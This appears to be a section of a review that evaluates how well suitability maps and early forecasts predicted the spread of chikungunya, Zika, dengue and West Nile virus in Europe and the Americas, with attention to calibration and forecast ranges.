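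Every mosquito trait here varies with temperature $T$. $a$ is the biting rate, $bc$ the mosquito's ability to catch and pass on the virus, $\mu$ its death rate, and $PDR$ one divided by the incubation period. $EFD$ is how many eggs females lay, $p_{EA}$ the share that become adults, and $MDR$ how quickly they do so. $N$ is the density of people and $r$ the rate at which they recover.

The formula gives a reproduction number above zero between 13.8°C and 31.9°C, with a peak at 25.6°C. The lower limit has a 95% range of 10.7°C to 17.4°C. An earlier estimate of that limit, based partly on experiments with dengue virus, was 16.2°C, with a range of 13.3°C to 19.9°C. If both ranges are roughly bell-shaped and independent, the two estimates differ by only about one standard error, which could easily be chance. Tegar and colleagues stress that chikungunya can spread at lower temperatures than researchers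 had recognised. They may be right, and using chikungunya data is a clear improvement.

The new limit is also an extrapolation, because the coldest experiments the team could use were at 18°C, four degrees above it. The limit is the temperature at which the fitted curves reach zero, so it depends on the curve shape the team chose. The data points are also scattered. The estimated share of mosquitoes that can transmit is 58% at 18°C, 52% at 20°C, 96% at 22°C and 50% at 26°C.

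To make the map, the team calculated $R_0$ for each day from 2007 to 2023 in squares of about 9 km. A square counts as at risk in a given month if $R_0$ was above the threshold on at least 95% of the days. In the map's caption, the team calls this a 95% probability of chikungunya transmission, but the 95% refers to the share of days warm enough for transmission. The chance of a local case in such a square could be tiny. In 2025, by far France's worst year, people caught chikungunya locally in 79 places in a country with about 35,000 municipalities.

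The team also divided each $R_0$ by its value at the best temperature for transmission, to avoid estimating the ratio of people to mosquitoes in every square. This is reasonable for comparing temperatures, but whether one case infects more than one other person depends on that ratio. A square with hardly any tiger mosquitoes can look the same on the map as one full of them.

### How far the Zika maps disagreed

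Several teams published Zika maps during the epidemic. *Consensus and conflict among ecological forecasts of Zika virus outbreaks in the United States* (Carlson, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) compared four for the 3,108 counties of the mainland. These were a version of Carlson's 2016 map with American records added, a map by Messina and colleagues made with boosted regression trees, one by Samy and colleagues made with MaxEnt, and a trait-based model by Mordecai and colleagues. The study counted a county as suitable if any part of it was.

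Five counties, four in Florida and one in Texas, had local outbreaks. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy figures, and the bottom row shows a map with nothing marked on it, for comparison.

| Map | Counties marked | People in them (millions) | Accuracy (%) | Outbreak counties marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson | 13 | 19.7 | 99.6 | 3 of 5 |
| Messina | 465 | 95.4 | 85.2 | 5 of 5 |
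| Samy | 1,616 | 270.2 | 48.2 | 5 of 5 |
| Mordecai, strictest setting | 1,937 | 218.4 | 37.8 | 4 or 5 of 5 |
| Mordecai, loosest setting | 3,108 | 321.0 | 0.2 | 5 of 5 |
| Empty map | 0 | 0 | 99.8 | 0 of 5 |

The maps cover from 13 counties to all of them, and from about 20 million people to the whole population. A planner who saw only one map could not have known how much the maps differed.

Accuracy is a poor way to choose between these maps because the correct answer is zero for nearly every county, as with West Nile virus. The 13-county map is more accurate than Messina's, even though it missed two of the five outbreak counties and Messina's missed none. A map that predicted no outbreaks would be more accurate than either.

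Much of the disagreement came from choices that usually get little attention, such as which data to include and how to count people. Samy and colleagues published four versions of their map, using the same method and records. The version with only climate and other environmental data marked 338 counties, and the one with only social data, such as population density and travel time, marked 2,197. Counting only the residents of the suitable part of each county reduces the populations at risk on the Carlson, Messina and Samy maps to 6, 38 and 99 million, about a third of the figures in the table.

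The strictest trait-based setting left out Los Angeles County, the most populous in the country, though all three maps made from records included it. Carlson and colleagues tried to settle such conflicts by majority vote among those three maps, which gave 383 counties. They then removed counties that were too cold in every month under the strictest trait-based setting, which excluded Los Angeles again. The vote doesn't give the probability that the resulting map is right. The three maps also used overlapping records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent maps would be.

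None of these maps could have predicted much from climate alone. Surveys on the Texas-Mexico border found far more past dengue infection on the Mexican side, although the climate was almost identical and mosquitoes were more abundant on the Texan side. Something else made the difference, perhaps how people live and how often mosquitoes get into their homes.

### Learning from travellers who infected nobody

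*Downgrading disease transmission risk estimates using terminal importations* (Fox, Bellan and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to correct a suitability map before a place has an outbreak. The method uses terminal importations, which are infected travellers whose arrival leads to no local cases. One such traveller is very little evidence, but hundreds are strong evidence that a place is less risky than the map showed.

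Fox and colleagues started with published models that estimated Zika's reproduction number in each of Texas's 254 counties, month by month, from temperature, the probability of finding the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* and local wealth. They classed a county as at risk if its reproduction number had at least a 1% chance of exceeding 1 in some month, and 119 counties met that test.

In 2016, Texas recorded 298 infected travellers and, through ordinary reporting, two local cases, both in Cameron County at the state's southern tip. Health workers found four more there by searching for cases, but Fox and colleagues left these out of the main analysis because their model didn't cover active searches.

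Doctors miss most Zika infections, so the lack of local cases could have meant only that nobody noticed them. The model allows for this. If each infection has a probability $p$ of detection, and infections spread as unevenly as the parameter $k$ implies, the chance that a traveller infects nobody whom doctors detect is

$$\left(1+\frac{pR}{k}\right)^{-k}$$

This formula counts only the people whom the traveller infects directly, while the full model also counts later infections in the chain. Fox and colleagues took $p$ to be about 5.7%, and $k$ to be 0.12 by analogy with dengue. If $R$ were 1, the chance of seeing no local cases after one traveller would be 95%, so seeing none would be almost no evidence about $R$. After 100 travellers, the chance of seeing none would be about 1% if $R$ were 1 and about 33% if $R$ were 0.2.

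Fox and colleagues multiplied all the county estimates by a single scaling factor, which they estimated from the data at 0.19 (95% range 0.05 to 0.48). This lowered the estimates by about 80% on average. Only six counties were still at risk, with median reproduction numbers between 0.25 and 0.29.

All six counties are near Houston. Harris County, which contains the city, had more infected travellers than any other county, and its estimate fell because they did not start outbreaks. Estimates stayed uncertain where few travellers had arrived, so the six counties remained on the list largely for lack of evidence, which is the right way to treat them.

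By early November, before the two local cases appeared, the scaling factor had fallen to 0.06, with a range of 0.002 to 0.30. By the end of the year, after both cases, it had tripled, though it was still inside that range. In a test that counted all the November cases in Cameron County, 83 counties were at risk instead of six. Conclusions about a new place can depend heavily on a few patients and on how health workers found them.

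Fox and colleagues then checked the revised estimates against 2017. Using the 26 travellers recorded up to September, they expected 0.08 detected local cases, with a range of 0 to 1. Allowing for several hundred undetected travellers, they expected 1.3, with a range of 0 to 7. Doctors detected one case, which is within both ranges, but a single result can't show whether the ranges were the right width.

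The model also got the season wrong. It put the highest risk in summer, but six of the seven local cases in the two years came in November and December. A single scaling factor can't correct this, because it lowers the risk in every county and month by the same proportion. Shifting the predicted risk two months later improved the fit moderately and hardly changed the overall size of the risk.

Texas was also spraying, testing and running public campaigns at the time. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of these measures from the underlying risk, so the low numbers apply to Texas with its response in place. A state with the same climate and a weaker health service might not have numbers as low. They also don't claim that suitability maps always exaggerate the risk.

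### Chikungunya in Strasbourg and Ticino

In Europe, by contrast, the surprises were cases further north than before. *Multiple early local transmissions of chikungunya virus, Mainland France, from May 2025* (Fournier, Durand and colleagues, 2025) lists a case in Lipsheim, just south of Strasbourg, in a person who fell ill on 26 June 2025. It was the first known local transmission in the Grand Est region of a virus carried by tiger mosquitoes. Investigators never found the traveller who brought the virus.

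In 2026, Switzerland had four chikungunya cases on Ticino's Magadino plain. ECDC (2026), the EU's disease control agency, confirms that they were the first reported in the country, and the Swiss health ministry's page, FOPH's *Chikungunya*, records them as the first in the canton.

Simonin (2025), in *Europe Faces Multiple Arboviral Threats in 2025*, says Strasbourg's latitude was historically considered unsuitable for sustained transmission of mosquito-borne viruses, but cites no map. One case in Lipsheim isn't sustained transmission, so it doesn't contradict that description. Tegar and colleagues criticise earlier European maps for using dengue or *Aedes aegypti* data, or for treating the effect of temperature as linear or dividing it into categories. They compare temperature limits with earlier work but don't check which towns the older maps had marked.

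Strasbourg's summer months average roughly 19 to 21°C, and the Magadino plain averages about 22°C in July. Both are above the earlier limit of 16.2°C, so an older map based on that limit should have included both places in midsummer. At the upper end of that estimate's range, 19.9°C, Strasbourg would have qualified only in its hottest weeks. The published range therefore already reflected the uncertainty about Strasbourg, but a map with a single cut-off would not have shown it.

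The Lipsheim case can't show that the new limit is better, because June 2025 was probably warm enough under either limit. Simonin reports unusually early heat that year, from late May. Ticino might be more informative, depending on when the four people caught the virus. In August, transmission would have been possible under both limits. In October, when the plain averages about 13°C, it would have been possible only in mild spells, even under the new limit. The date the authorities confirmed the cases doesn't establish when the people were infected.

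The 2026 map, published in February before the Swiss cases, shows three to five months of risk a year in Switzerland. This warning was correct but not very specific, because France, Belgium, Poland and Lithuania have the same rating and about half of Europe's area is suitable for transmission in July and August.

The ranking of countries is a harder test, and the results so far are poor. The top category, six months or more, contains Albania, Greece, Italy, Malta, Portugal and Spain. The table gives ECDC's counts of local cases in France and Italy, along with the Swiss cases.

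| Country | Months at risk per year on the 2026 map | Local cases, 2025 | Local cases, 2026 to 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 6 or more | 384 | 1 |
| France | 3 to 5 | 788 | 207 |
| Switzerland | 3 to 5 | 0 | 4 |

ECDC (2025) gives the final French total as 788, a little below the 809 in the Bergerac study. No other country reported local cases to the agency in either year, including Greece, Spain, Portugal and Malta, which are all in the top category. Two seasons are limited evidence, and countries differ in how hard they look for cases. Still, Italy went from 384 cases to one and its rating did not change, because the map averages the weather from 2007 to 2023.

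Mosquito numbers gave no warning in Ticino either. SUPSI's *Rapporto di attivita 2025 Sorveglianza e controllo della zanzara tigre in Ticino* (2026) reported that the canton's tiger mosquito population had been stable or falling in 2025, despite favourable weather, and that there had been no local transmission. The Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute's *Expert comment chikungunya transmission risk in Switzerland* had looked at Strasbourg instead, warning that the case near the city, about 100 km from Basel, meant local transmission could happen in Switzerland too. That was good judgement, but the comment gave no probability, so we can't measure how good.

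Dengue may be the next test. Swissinfo reported that Basel's cantonal laboratory considered local dengue possible but much less likely than chikungunya, because dengue virus needs significantly higher temperatures. Zezza-Torriani, Nobile and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of dengue virus in Aedes albopictus following imported dengue cases*, report that scientists found the virus in tiger mosquitoes in Ticino in August and September 2026, after infected travellers had arrived. They found no more after mosquito control. The virus had therefore passed from travellers to local mosquitoes, though an infected mosquito isn't a human case.

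### Where travellers bring the virus

Travel best explains the French and Italian numbers. By 10 July 2025, 1,911 people had brought chikungunya into mainland France, 89% of them after travel linked to Réunion. The strain was well adapted to the tiger mosquito. For the first time, local transmission began in May, when mosquito numbers should still have been low. In 2026, Santé publique France's *Enhanced Surveillance Bulletin of July 29, 2026* (2026) reported only 87 imported cases between 1 May and 26 July, and the first local case of the year appeared in the Tarn, in the south.

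Two towns with the same rating on a map can therefore face very different risks. If each infected traveller has a 3% chance of causing a local case, the risk is 3% for a town that receives one infected traveller in a season and about 70% for a town that receives 40.

*Risk assessment and perspectives of local transmission of chikungunya and dengue* (Menegale, Manica and colleagues, 2025) maps the risk in Italy in more detail than the continental maps. It estimates the reproduction number in 100 m squares from mosquito captures, temperature and population density, and compares the map with six outbreaks between 2007 and 2023. Three were of chikungunya and three of dengue, and they ranged from 11 to 206 cases.

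Where there had been outbreaks, the map's estimates for the surrounding area agreed with the peak reproduction numbers that Menegale and colleagues calculated separately from patients' dates of illness. In five of the six outbreaks, the map's estimate was above 1 when the first local patient fell ill. In the sixth, Rome's 2023 dengue outbreak, the map's average estimate stayed slightly below 1, as did the estimate from patients' dates of illness. But the map's estimate varied so much across the city that scattered clusters were still plausible.

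But many other parts of Italy had a similar risk and no outbreak. Menegale and colleagues concluded that the location of outbreaks depended more on where infected travellers arrived than on differences in local risk. A comparison limited to outbreak sites can show that the map seldom misses a dangerous place. Measuring how often places with a given score have outbreaks also requires data on places where infected travellers arrived and no outbreak followed, which is the kind of data Fox and colleagues used in Texas.

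Travel is hard to predict as well. From 2006 to 2023, Italy recorded 1,435 imported cases of dengue and 142 of chikungunya. Menegale and colleagues therefore expected local dengue outbreaks to become more frequent, although their map showed a higher local risk for chikungunya. Italy had 213 local dengue cases in 2024. In 2025 it had 4 local cases of dengue and 384 of chikungunya, after the epidemic in Réunion had changed which virus travellers were carrying.

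As in France, the response also affected how large the outbreaks grew. In most of the six, the reproduction number fell below 1 within 15 days of detection, as health workers began mosquito control. An outbreak's size is therefore a poor test of a map's accuracy.

### West Nile virus moves north

Maps made from past records are particularly weak when a virus is still spreading, as with West Nile virus in France. Until recently, most French cases occurred near the Mediterranean. Simonin reports that France had 59 local cases in 2025, around 20 of them in the Paris region, including some in the city itself.

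The mosquito that carries the virus, *Culex pipiens*, is native to Europe and widespread, so it was probably in Paris long before the virus was. A model trained on earlier records would have had many positive examples from the south and almost none from the north. It would probably have scored Paris too low, because it would have treated the places where the virus had been as the places where it could live.

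The first two French West Nile cases of the 2026 season, which Santé publique France reported in July, were again in the south. Infections usually peak in late summer, so these two cases show little about how far north the virus got. Belgium had its first human infections the same year, which suggests that the virus's northern limit in Europe was still moving.

### Whether a suitability map should count as a forecast

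A suitability map shows where a virus could spread if it arrived, so a quiet year in a suitable place doesn't contradict it. Carlson and colleagues distinguish two purposes for these maps. Some mapmakers try to draw the final boundary of the disease, and for them marking too much is as bad as marking too little. Others want to help agencies prepare, and for them leaving out a place that later has an outbreak is a much worse mistake than marking too much. By the second standard, the map that marked 465 counties for five outbreaks succeeded, and the one that marked 13 and missed two failed.

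This defence works when a map is used to rule places out. If a region is too cold all year, even at the lower end of the range for the temperature limit, an agency can reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

Epidemiologists also feed the maps into models of outbreak size. Fox and colleagues' first estimates for Texas, for example, relied on a map of *Aedes aegypti*. Carlson and colleagues ran generic epidemic simulations on the Zika maps to see how uncertainty in the maps affected estimates of outbreak size. The average simulated outbreak ranged from about 13 million to 199 million cases, when the real number was in the hundreds. They had deliberately assumed very large mosquito populations, so the size of the error means little. The fifteenfold spread matters more, because most of it came from the choice of map.

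Some mapmakers draw conclusions about how likely an epidemic is. Carlson, Dougherty and Getz used their 2016 map to argue that fear of a mosquito-borne Zika epidemic in the mainland United States might rest on limited or biased science. They turned out to be right, but their argument was a forecast based on a model whose scores can't give a probability. Tegar and colleagues suggest that their results may help target public health work.

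To decide whether to prepare for a virus, a town needs to know the probability that it will spread there. Suppose preparing costs €50,000 and would save €1 million if the virus spread. Preparing is then worth the money if the chance of spread is above 5%. The town can't work out whether its chance is above 5% from a suitability score of 0.4 or a rating of three to five months. Overreaction also wastes money and does harm. Carlson and colleagues note that US states and cities spent millions of dollars preparing for Zika, some in areas with no recent record of the mosquito, and that spraying killed millions of honeybees.

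To turn a suitability score into a probability, a forecaster has to account for the number of infected travellers and the chance that one of them starts a chain of infection, as Johansson and colleagues did for the Caribbean in 2014. Evaluators can then compare the probabilities with what happened across many places, including those that had no outbreak.

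## Forecasts issued while a virus was entering new territory

Once a virus has arrived in a region, forecasters can use a few local cases as well as a map. Researchers have made forecasts at this stage for chikungunya and Zika in the Americas, dengue in southern Brazil and chikungunya in France. They made some live and others after the epidemic, fitting their models only to data from before each forecast date. Few checked how often the outcomes fell inside the stated ranges.

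### Chikungunya in the Americas, 2014–15

Chikungunya reached the Caribbean island of Saint Martin in December 2013 and spread through a region where almost nobody was immune. In 2014 DARPA asked entrants to forecast the cumulative cases in each country or territory for every week from September 2014 to February 2015. They could update their forecasts every month, and 38 reached the final evaluation.

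The DARPA chikungunya challenge provides little evidence of how well calibrated forecast ranges were. According to *Summary results of the 2014-2015 DARPA Chikungunya challenge*, DARPA gave up to 80 of the 100 points for forecasting case numbers and peaks and 20 for documenting the method and data. One prizewinner used a method that can't produce probabilities. Another simulated 2,000 outbreaks per country and had 95% prediction intervals, but submitted only the median. Its five-month forecast was too low by more than half for five outbreaks of over 1,000 cases.

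The top four entrants all fitted simple curves to each country's reported cases. The winner assumed that the growth of an outbreak depends only on the number of cases so far. In the simplest version, if $N$ is the cumulative number of cases and $K$ the final size, then

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

New cases rise, peak when half of the eventual cases have occurred, and then fall. The winner set each country's values by moving on-screen sliders until the curve matched the reports. The runner-up fitted S-shaped curves by hand in a spreadsheet.

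The organisers suggest that simple curves did better because they implicitly account for errors in reporting. If a country reports one infection in ten, a curve fitted to its reported cases will forecast reported cases, while a transmission model needs a separate estimate of the share reported. One entrant found that many countries reported cases intensively at first and less thoroughly later, which would make a transmission model's forecasts look too high late in the epidemic. The organisers call their analysis cursory, and the ranking is based on a handful of leading entries.

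These curves can't forecast a virus's arrival, because the formula gives zero new cases for ever if $N$ is zero. They also reveal very little about an outbreak's final size early on. After 100 cases, growth per case is $0.99r$ if the outbreak will end at 10,000 cases and $0.999r$ if it will end at 100,000. Weekly reports are far too noisy to show a difference of less than 1%. The runner-up's curves worked for about half of the countries, and best where there were many cases.

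DARPA's entrants also started late in the epidemic. When the challenge began, the Americas had reported about 660,000 cases, more than half of the 1.25 million reported by the time it ended. Cases had already peaked in most of the Latin Caribbean, but the rules didn't allow entrants to name a past week as the peak, so their best available answer was the first week allowed.

*A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases* (Hosseini, Cohnstaedt and Scoglio, 2025) applied the same kind of curve to dengue in Florida, which had more than 60 locally acquired cases in 2022 and nearly 200 in 2023. The researchers refitted the curve each week and made 258 forecasts of cumulative cases, from one to four weeks ahead. One week ahead, 78% of the forecasts were within two cases of the reported total, but this accuracy is easier to achieve because most of a cumulative total is already known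 a week earlier. The researchers picked out the four outbreaks from the complete record, so the forecasts did not test whether the method could predict if a single case would lead to an outbreak.

They describe their ranges as calibrated, but they evaluated the forecasts by the size of the errors and the logarithmic score, which don't measure how often the outcome fell within the range. A rough check suggests that their simpler model's ranges were probably too narrow. The model draws its range from a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 13 cases for the 165 at which the largest outbreak ended. The typical error four weeks ahead in that outbreak was 15.7 cases. A Bayesian version, which allowed for uncertainty in the final size and the reports, had the better logarithmic score in 7 of 8 weeks of the third outbreak but in only 6 of 14 weeks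 of the largest.

### Zika in 2015–17

Researchers published many predictions during the Zika epidemic, but often in a form that nobody could score. *A systematic review and evaluation of Zika virus forecasting and prediction research* (Kobres, Chretien and colleagues, 2019) covered 73 studies published by 1 March 2017. Of these, 31 (43%) gave uncertainty for all their predictions, 13 for some and 28 for none. About three quarters used deterministic models, which always produce the same epidemic from the same inputs and so leave out chance unless the modeller adds it separately.

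Kobres and colleagues didn't count how many studies made forecasts that could be scored, but their breakdown of topics gives a rough limit. Four studies predicted the size of the epidemic's peak, four its timing, eight its trajectory and five its final size. One study can appear in several of these groups, so between 8 and 21 of the 73 forecast the course of the epidemic. If 43% of those gave full uncertainty, as in the whole sample, at most about nine had ranges that could be checked against case counts. Twenty-one studies estimated reproduction numbers, which nobody can observe directly. Twenty-five predicted where the virus would spread, and those predictions can be scored for calibration only if they are probabilities.

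Another problem was that 51% of the predictions appeared after the epidemic had peaked in the Americas. These forecasts may be honest, but readers can't be sure that knowing the outcome didn't influence the modellers. Preprints made results available a median of 119 days earlier, but only 30% of the studies had one.

The best evidence on Zika forecasts is itself retrospective. Oidtman, Omodei and colleagues (2021), in *Trade-offs between individual and ensemble forecasts of an emerging infectious disease*, went back to Colombia's 2015–16 epidemic and built 16 models of it. The models combined four assumptions about how people move around the country, two about how weather and mosquitoes affect transmission, and two about how many times the virus arrived. The team ran each model as follows:

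1. They simulated 20,000 epidemics, each with different values for the unknown quantities.
2. Every four weeks, they compared the simulations with the cases reported in Colombia's 31 mainland departments.
3. They dropped simulations that fitted badly and copied those that fitted well.
4. They ran the new set forward to make the next forecast.

The first forecasts gave very low case numbers in most departments, and many of the simulations produced no epidemic. After 12 weeks of data, the team had dropped nearly all of the simulations without an epidemic. By week 24, many models correctly forecast that cases were at or near their peak.

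An ensemble that weighted all 16 models equally was better on average than any individual model at forecasting the peak week, the peak size and the week by which a department would have ten cases. Early on, a few models that included travel between departments did up to 1% better than the ensemble. Models without travel were the most accurate around the peak, when most infections came from local spread. Travel data are therefore most useful when a virus is arriving and local case counts are least informative.

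Oidtman and colleagues also tried weighting the models by their recent performance. At week 12, one model received 80% of the weight. But the best weights kept changing during the epidemic, and the performance-weighted ensemble had a larger error than the equally weighted one (0.705 against 0.640). CDC's flu ensembles had a similar problem with training in the volatile 2024–25 season, although training usually helped them.

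The equal-weight ensemble's ranges were sometimes so wide that their upper and lower ends differed by orders of magnitude. Oidtman and colleagues list this as a limitation because such ranges may be of little use to health officials. Early in an invasion, though, a very wide range may be right, and the study's logarithmic scores can't show whether these ranges were too wide. The team also had complete case reports, whereas a live forecaster would have had delayed ones.

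### Dengue moves into southern Brazil

Dengue has been common in much of Brazil for decades. Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute, reports that it has spread to the south and to higher altitudes, where no outbreaks had been recorded before. Forecasters could check their forecast ranges against case counts there because Brazil counts cases everywhere, including in districts that used to have few.

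Freitas, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical model for forecasting probabilistic epidemic bands for dengue cases*, forecast a whole year of cases, starting each October, in Brazil's 118 health districts. Their Bayesian model uses nothing but past case counts. In week $t$, the number of cases in district $h$ follows a negative binomial distribution with mean $\lambda_{t,h}$, where

$$\log \lambda_{t,h}=\alpha_h+\beta_{w,h}+\gamma_{s,h}$$

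Here $\alpha_h$ is the district's usual level, $\beta_{w,h}$ is the effect of the week of the year, and $\gamma_{s,h}$ shows whether season $s$ was good or bad. Nobody knows $\gamma$ for the coming season, so the model draws it at random from a bell curve centred on zero, with a width estimated from past seasons. Many draws produce a distribution of possible seasons. The 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles divide this distribution into four "epidemic bands", and cases above the 90th percentile count as exceptionally high.

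If the bands were well calibrated, about 12 of the 118 districts would be above the 90th percentile in an average year and 59 would be below the median. In 2022–23, 30 were above the 90th percentile and only 45 were below the median. All three southern states, Paraná, Santa Catarina and Rio Grande do Sul, had exceptionally high numbers. In 2023–24, 70 districts were above the 90th percentile, and numbers were exceptionally high in the south and in states in every other region.

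As with the flu hub's states, one bad year can cause misses in many districts at once, so the 30 misses are weaker evidence than 30 independent ones would be. The model doesn't account for this because it gives each district its own independent $\gamma$. When it adds up the 118 districts, good years in some offset bad years in others. The national range is therefore too narrow if bad years tend to hit all districts together, as in 2023–24.

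The next table gives the national forecasts, in millions of cases.

| Season | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 2.37 | 1.44 |
| 2023–24 | 1.07 | 1.45 | 2.22 | 6.45 |
| 2024–25 | 1.53 | 2.21 | 3.80 | forecast only |

The 90th percentile fell slightly before the record season, when cases were nearly three times that percentile. It rose by 71% once the data included that season.

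The size of the change shows how little information the model had about extreme years. It had only eight seasons of data before the record one. If each national forecast is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with the published median and 90th percentile, the 2023–24 forecast gave a season of 6.45 million cases or more a chance of about 1 in 1,200, and the 2024–25 forecast gave it a chance of about 1 in 50. The first figure is probably too extreme, since the published percentiles suggest a longer upper tail, but a single season clearly changed the estimate a great deal.

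A further problem in the south was that the model has no trend, so it treats every season as a fresh draw from the same distribution. In a district where dengue is becoming established, the years of local data describe the time before the disease settled in.

Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't anticipate epidemics unlike any in the past, and they recommend it for places where dengue is endemic and at least five years of data exist. They designed the bands mainly as an alarm. A district that rises above its 90th percentile is having an unusual year, which is useful to know even if such years happen more than 10% of the time. The bands worked reasonably well as an alarm in the south, but a hospital manager who had planned beds for the 90th percentile would have had far too few.

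### Brazil's forecasting challenges

The organisers of Infodengue, Brazil's dengue early-warning system, and Mosqlimate, a project on climate and mosquito-borne disease, invited other teams to forecast dengue in 2024 and 2025. According to *Forecasting Arbovirus Diseases* (Codeço, 2024), the aim in 2024 was to forecast each state's 2025 season with an ensemble of independent models. Six teams first tested their models on ten targets, covering two years in each of five states.

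In *Leveraging probabilistic forecasts for dengue preparedness and control*, the challenge organisers link the models' uneven results mainly to the unusual conditions of 2024. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *New models improve dengue forecasting in Brazil amid unprecedented outbreaks* reports that the centre's model, which uses temperature, rainfall and drought, was among the best in that record year. But the challenge opened in June 2024, after the epidemic's usual April peak, so the teams knew they were modelling a record year. This may have influenced their choices even if they fitted their models only to earlier data.

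Fifteen teams submitted 19 models to the 2025 challenge, and the organisers used 15 of the models: five machine-learning, four Bayesian, three mechanistic and three autoregressive, which predict from a series' own recent values. The machine-learning models included Chronos-Bolt, a pretrained time-series model. Coelho (2025) reports in *Infodengue-Mosqlimate Challenge 2025* that an ensemble of the five models that did best in the first two test seasons was on average 12% more accurate than the best single model in the next season, as measured by WIS divided by the number of cases.

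In *Modelagem preditiva colaborativa para a previsão da dengue no Brasil*, Ganem, Araújo and colleagues (2026) report that the ensemble had more precise intervals and a better continuous ranked probability score than the individual models. Like WIS, this score rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges. None of these results shows that the intervals were calibrated. Brazil's health ministry used the ensemble in both seasons.

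The way the organisers combined the models matters for unfamiliar seasons. In 2024 they used a logarithmic pool, which multiplies the models' probabilities together and rescales the result, so an outcome keeps much probability only if every model gives it a reasonable amount. Suppose two models forecast a season, one centred on 1,000 cases and the other on 5,000, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the natural logarithmic scale. An equal-weight logarithmic pool gives a 95% range of about 840 to 5,960 cases. Averaging the models' probabilities instead gives a wider range, about 440 to 11,400.

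The logarithmic pool's forecast is no less certain than either model's, even though the models disagree by a factor of five. In 2025 the organisers switched to the median of the models' percentiles, and Coelho found that this gave similar results. Both methods mostly average away disagreement between models, which in a newly affected area may be the best available sign that nobody knows what will happen. The forecasts were also for whole states, so a large city with a long history of dengue can hide a large forecasting error in a district that the virus has only just reached.

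### Chikungunya in France, 2025

The French forecasts address the question most directly, because the team made them in real time for towns with no history of the disease. Tegar and colleagues adapted a dengue model. It simulates tiger mosquitoes from egg to adult as temperature, rainfall and evaporation change, and links them to a model of people who are susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or recovered. For chikungunya, the team replaced the dengue values for how quickly and how often mosquitoes become able to transmit the virus.

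The team used cases reported between 1 May and 22 July 2025. In each of 12 municipalities, they placed one infected person, or two in Salon-de-Provence and Grosseto-Prugna, in the most populated 4 km² square on the date the first known patient fell ill. They then ran the model to the end of the season. It predicted that rapid growth would start between mid-July and late September and that the larger outbreaks would peak between 20 September and 2 October, so health agencies could have had two to three months' warning. For Salon-de-Provence, it predicted a peak of 54 new cases a day.

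The next table gives the projected and reported size of each outbreak.

| Municipality | Projected cases | "95%" range | Upper end divided by lower end | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salon-de-Provence | 2,103 | 1,010 to 3,196 | 3.2 | 12 |
| Bernis | 1,120 | 430 to 1,809 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Castries | 414 | 133 to 695 | 5.2 | 17 |
| La Crau | 220 | 68 to 372 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Toulon | 211 | 76 to 384 | 5.1 | 1 |
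| Prades-le-Lez | 203 | 61 to 345 | 5.7 | 1 |
| Saint-Brès | 180 | 58 to 301 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Grosseto-Prugna | 168 | 39 to 333 | 8.5 | 14 |
| Fréjus | 136 | 33 to 213 | 6.4 | 84 |
| Montoison | 4.4 | 1.3 to 7.4 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Lipsheim | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claix | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 4.0 | 5 |

Investigators later placed Saint-Brès's suspected case in neighbouring Castries, so Saint-Brès had no outbreak. Excluding Saint-Brès, 2 of the 11 ranges contain the reported number. In every town the upper end of the range is less than nine times the lower end, which is very narrow for a virus's first season in a place.

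The team examined one uncertainty that their ranges leave out, the date the virus arrived. For the three towns with weekly case counts, they moved the start date back until the simulated cases best matched the reports. The best-fitting dates were 12 to 18 days before the first known patient fell ill. That gap is plausible if the first infected person was a traveller whom no doctor diagnosed.

Tegar and colleagues say that their results can identify which places face large outbreaks, which would be useful even if the projected sizes were wrong. But across the 11 towns, the rank correlation between projected and reported size is about zero. The largest reported outbreak, in Fréjus, was eighth in the projected order, and Bernis, projected second, had one case. The reported cases therefore don't support the ranking, although 11 towns is a small sample, four of them tied at one case each, and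 the local response could have changed the order.

The 12 municipalities with forecasts reported 141 cases in total, against a projected total of about 4,760. The other 668 of France's 809 local cases were in places that had reported none by 22 July, including Bergerac, which had about 100. The team had no forecasts for these places because its model can't produce a forecast for a town until the town has had a first case.

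#### Was it the response, or chance, or the model?

If mosquito control explains the small outbreaks, as Tegar and colleagues believe, it must have prevented more than 99% of the projected cases in Salon-de-Provence. The town had reported 13 cases by 1 August and ended with 12, presumably after a correction, so transmission stopped around the time the model projected it would accelerate.

The outbreak in Bergerac provides a partial test. Doctors confirmed the first case there on 6 August, when about 15 people had already fallen ill. *Surveillance and control efficacy of the Bergerac, France, 2025 chikungunya outbreak* describes a simulation run afterwards with a closely related model, using the actual weather and assuming no mosquito control. The researchers chose the arrival date that best fitted cases up to 10 August, the day before spraying began. The simulated cases stayed close to the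 reported cases until about 8 September, then rose well above them, roughly two weeks after health workers had greatly increased the spraying.

This is decent evidence that the model can reproduce an outbreak and that a large response can cut one short. But it also makes the explanation for the other towns less certain, since the researchers concluded that the more limited spraying in Bergerac's first four weeks had little effect. Early spraying in Salon-de-Provence may well have worked better because fewer mosquitoes carried the virus, but the Bergerac results don't show that it did.

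Chance could also explain much of the gap. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and very uneven spread, 93% of single introductions die out even with no response. If 13 people were infectious at once, there would still be about a 39% chance that none of them started a lasting chain of infection. Under these assumptions, we would usually expect a one-case outbreak in Bernis, Toulon or Prades-le-Lez.

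### What a handful of invasions can't show

These examples cover only a few invasions, even if there were many forecasts for each. The French towns, for example, shared a summer and a source of infected travellers. If a forecaster's ranges were poorly calibrated in one invasion, we can't tell whether they usually are or whether that year was unlucky.

Researchers also choose their cases after the event, and they have good reasons to choose places that had an epidemic. Oidtman and colleagues picked Colombia partly because its Zika epidemic was well recorded. If a forecaster gives each of 100 towns a 10% chance of an outbreak and ten of them have one, the forecasts were calibrated. But a study of only those ten towns would make the forecasts look far too low, and a study of the other 90 would make them look too high.

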